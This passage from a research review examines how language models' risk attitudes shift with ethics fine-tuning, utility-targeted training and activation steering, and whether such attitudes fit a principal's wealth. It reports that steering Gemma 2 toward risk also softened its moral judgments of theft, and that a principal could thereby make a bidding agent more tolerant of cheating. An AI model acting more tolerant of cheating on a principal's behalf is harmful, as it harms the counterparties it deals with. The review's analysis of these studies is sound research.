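The causal evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Ouyang and colleagues trained five models further on 178 example conversations covering harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each example pairs a good reply with a bad one. The good reply to a request for bomb-making instructions, for instance, is a refusal. Mistral 7B, a small open model with few built-in restrictions, changed the most. It chose the good reply on about half of the test questions before training and on nearly all of them afterward.

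The table shows Mistral's average answers before training, after training on one kind of example, and after training on all three.

| Task | Before | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Honesty only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet (of $10) | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Six gambles (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
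| Portfolio (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Training on all three kinds made Mistral more cautious in every task. Training on helpfulness or honesty alone raised the share it invested in stocks, even though both versions then always described themselves as risk averse.

The headline estimate is that a 10% rise in ethics scores lowers risk appetite by 2–8%, where 10% means ten percentage points more good replies and 2–8% is roughly a share of each task's scale. In the bet, for example, a ten-point rise is associated with staking 81 cents less out of $10.

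The estimate uses more than 2,000 answers per task, but they come from only five models, so there are only five changes in ethics scores to compare. GPT-4o's score, already high at 94% good replies before the extra training, fell to 92% instead of rising, and its risk attitude hardly changed.

The two versions of each model in this experiment differ only in the extra training, so that training must have changed the answers. The ranking can't support a causal claim like this. The ethical content of the training may not be the reason for the change, though. A control version trained on the same number of examples about cooking or geography would show how much any small amount of training shifts these answers.

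Such a control matters because the fully trained Mistral seems to have become less responsive to prompts. Whether told to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse, it staked nothing and chose the second-safest gamble. Its portfolio scores were 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61, respectively. The version trained only on honesty staked slightly more when told to be risk averse ($4.33) than when told to be risk loving ($4.01). Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as caution that instructions can't override. But a model that gives one answer whatever the prompt would produce the same numbers, and its answers wouldn't measure a risk attitude.

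The same doubt applies to a test with real business text. The researchers had each version of Mistral read 9,348 transcripts of earnings calls by large companies and predict whether the company would raise or cut its investment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full training. The researchers describe this as excessive caution, but a score of zero can also mean that the transcript contains no relevant information, and at least half of the fully trained model's scores were exactly zero.

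### Why heavily trained models can still be risk neutral

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are close to risk neutral in simple gambles, and OpenAI's models moved toward risk neutrality from one generation to the next. Because developers train the newest assistants extensively for safety, this suggests that ethical training doesn't always make models cautious.

The two findings are compatible. Ouyang and colleagues added only safety training to finished models and asked for answers without reasoning. Developers combine safety training with extensive training in mathematics and reasoning, which is associated with expected-value maximization, and newer models usually calculate before they choose. Safety training may still affect choices that calculation does less to settle, such as those at stakes of $10 million, where several frontier models show extra caution. The tuning experiment shows that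 safety training can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't predict the risk attitude of a model that has had many other kinds of training.

Anyone who relies on a measured risk attitude should measure it again after each model update. If 178 examples can cut a model's average stake from $5.65 to $1.05, a routine safety update could unintentionally change an agent's bids.

### Pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

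*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared six small open models at different stages of training: two base models, their two instruction-tuned versions, a mathematics model and a reasoning model. Each model chose one lottery from each of thousands of pairs, with average payoffs of $100 to $1,000. The researchers fitted several utility formulas to the choices and checked how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting.

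The best formula predicted 94% and 83% of the instruction-tuned models' choices, but only 60–75% of the other models' choices. Guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more like agents with a utility function, while base models and models "aligned" with human feedback deviate from all the formulas.

That conclusion is shaky for two reasons. The "aligned" group consists of the mathematics model and the reasoning model, and leaves out an instruction-tuned model that, according to the paper's appendix, was trained to match human preferences. The researchers also limited every answer to 50 tokens, which left the reasoning model almost no room to reason.

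The fitting also seems to have failed in places. Epstein–Zin utility, a formula designed for choices over time, was the best fit for Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct and predicted about 94% of its choices. For a single lottery, it ranks options in essentially the same order as constant relative risk aversion, here with a coefficient of 3.5. Constant relative risk aversion was one of the other formulas tested, so it should have predicted about as many choices, but it predicted 56%.

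The scale of the utilities is a likely cause. With a coefficient of 3.5, the utilities of $400 and $600 differ by less than one ten-millionth, so the choices look random unless the decisiveness parameter is enormous, which the researchers' starting assumptions made very unlikely. Some of the other low scores may also come from the fitting method rather than the models.

If the estimate for Llama is right, the model is strongly risk averse. It would value the $50/$150 gamble at about $64.

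### Training a model to a chosen attitude

Wang and colleagues also tried to give the models new risk attitudes. They used a target utility function to choose between lotteries, then tried to make each model choose the same way. Putting up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples didn't help. Further training did, especially direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred option and lowers that of the rejected one.

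The table gives results for two of the six targets: logarithmic utility and an extreme risk seeker with a coefficient of −5, who would value the $50/$150 gamble at $134. The last two columns are scores on a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, where 23–28 is average and 33 or more is high.

| Model | Matches logarithmic target | Matches risk-seeking target | Survey, before | Survey, after risk-seeking training |
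|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), base | 92.3% | 97.6% | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), instruction-tuned | 92.2% | 98.3% | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), base | 90.0% | 93.7% | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), instruction-tuned | 88.6% | 97.8% | 22.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math (7B) | 89.8% | 97.6% | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8B) | 85.2% | 94.7% | 24.9 | 28.6 |

The target choices include some randomness, so even the true utility function would match only 94.3% of them for the logarithmic target and 99.9% for the risk-seeking one. The two targets often require opposite choices, so the training clearly changed what the models did. The percentages are weaker evidence that the models learned exactly the right curvature, because a model could match either target well without it. For example, an agent with a coefficient of 0.71, another of the six targets, would agree with the logarithmic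 agent on most pairs.

Buchanan and Foster measured the curvature itself. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose portfolios according to their quadratic formula, V = μ − β(μ² + SD²), with β set in advance. For each pair of portfolios, the training moved the difference between the model's scores for "A" and "B" toward κ times the difference in the target's V.

One target was nearly risk neutral (β = 0.0001), and the other was moderately risk averse (β = 0.0045). Under the first target, a portfolio with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation is better than one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation by the equivalent of 6.8 percentage points of return. Under the second, the riskier portfolio is worse by 0.3 points.

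| | Before training | Nearly risk-neutral target | Risk-averse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target β | none | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Relative risk aversion at a return of zero | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Decisiveness, κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Score for identical options (1 is perfect) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Effect of an irrelevant third portfolio, in points of return | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

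The values in the last row are converted from the published test scores, with each average treated as a single comparison. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured values. Both targets actually lie outside the intervals calculated from their own standard errors, but the misses are so small that they would affect almost no choices.

The improvement in the last row may matter as much for mechanisms as the new β. The training directly penalized any effect of an irrelevant option and any preference for the first label. Training took 0.9 hours for one target and 2.5 hours for the other. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a developer can give a model nearly linear utility over a range of returns, with stable strengths of preference.

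### Does the new attitude carry over?

Buchanan and Foster tested their trained models on new pairs of portfolios but not on other kinds of decisions, and they leave open whether the risk attitude would persist with longer reasoning. They also don't report testing the trained models with a different layout. Showing the options as a compact table had lowered the untrained model's β to 0.00015, shifting it almost as much as training did, so a change of layout might also reverse the effect of training.

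Wang and colleagues tested transfer more widely. Their models still matched the target 71–94% of the time when choosing among four lotteries instead of two, compared with 25% for guessing. The models trained toward an extreme taste for risk also scored higher on the financial survey, but only by 3–5 points. Telling instruction-tuned models without this training to act like aggressive investors had a much larger effect, raising their scores to 42 and 45.

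Training Qwen2.5 (7B) on lotteries changed how it answered the financial questions on a questionnaire, such as whether it would bet a day's income on a horse race. Its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. Training on gambles for money therefore seems to change how a model treats such gambles, without making it generally bold or cautious.

This narrowness is mostly an advantage for a bidding agent, because a risk-neutral bidder should still be careful about safety. But many agreements involve risks that are not stated in dollars, such as a late delivery or a lost customer. An agent trained on lotteries might revert to its default risk attitude for those.

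### Steering through the model's activations

A third method leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal activity while it runs. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma 2 (9B) in three steps:

1. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and a random one replaced the other. Gambles that the model prefers stay longer, so the record gives a map of how attractive it finds each mix of probabilities.
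2. They showed the model each gamble again, asked how appealing it was, and recorded the internal activity. A regression then found the combination of activity that best predicted the map. This combination is the steering direction.
3. They added a multiple of that direction to the model's activity as it answered new questions, or subtracted it.

Adding the direction made the model choose gambles over sure amounts more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The test used four choices, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. A direction based on the model's stated certainty equivalents also worked, while one based on contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. The researchers show the size of these shifts only in a chart and don't convert them into a risk premium or a coefficient. They also used the same four choices to pick the best layer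 for steering, which probably makes the method look more effective than it would on new choices.

The direction might represent a preference for gambles in general rather than risk, because the map records how strongly the model prefers each gamble, and that depends on the average payoff as well as the spread. An agent with a stronger general preference for gambles would look risk seeking on these tests even if its utility for money hadn't changed shape.

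Unlike lottery training, steering had broad effects. It changed the model's risk ratings for 150 real-life activities, as well as its moral judgments. With the steering direction added, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A principal who used this method to make a bidder less cautious could also make it more tolerant of cheating. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so customers of closed models can't use it.

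### An installed attitude and the principal's own

These experiments make it plausible that a principal could obtain an agent that values money almost linearly. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect first-price bids suggest that an instruction may be enough with a capable model. Such an agent has the right kind of utility function for the mechanism, but whether the outcome is good for the principal depends on whether the principal values money the same way.

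Suppose a small firm has $10,000 and logarithmic utility, and its agent is risk neutral. The agent is offered a contract that is equally likely to gain the firm $8,000 or lose it $6,000, and accepts because the contract gains the firm $1,000 on average. But for the firm, an even chance of ending up with $18,000 or $4,000 is only as good as having $8,485 for certain, so the contract is as bad for it as a sure loss of $1,515. An auction among such agents would assign the contract efficiently according to their bids, but might give it to the firm least able to bear the risk.

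Training the agent to have logarithmic utility wouldn't necessarily fix this. Wang and colleagues applied their target functions to the lottery prizes alone, as if the user had no other money. A user with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in the bank would treat the $50/$150 gamble almost like a sure $100, so an agent that learned the logarithmic function perfectly would be much too cautious on that user's behalf. For stakes this small, a linear agent represents the user much better than a logarithmic one that ignores the bank balance, though it is badly wrong for the $14,000 swing in the firm's contract.

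None of these training targets includes the principal's wealth, which an agent would have to take into account to represent the principal at every scale. The targets also cover only choices between risky options, so they don't teach a model what to pay for a guaranteed outcome. A model could match a linear target perfectly and still offer more for the same flight when the prompt mentions a larger budget. To remove such income effects, a developer would have to train the model on purchases at different levels of wealth and then test it on goods that weren't in the training data.
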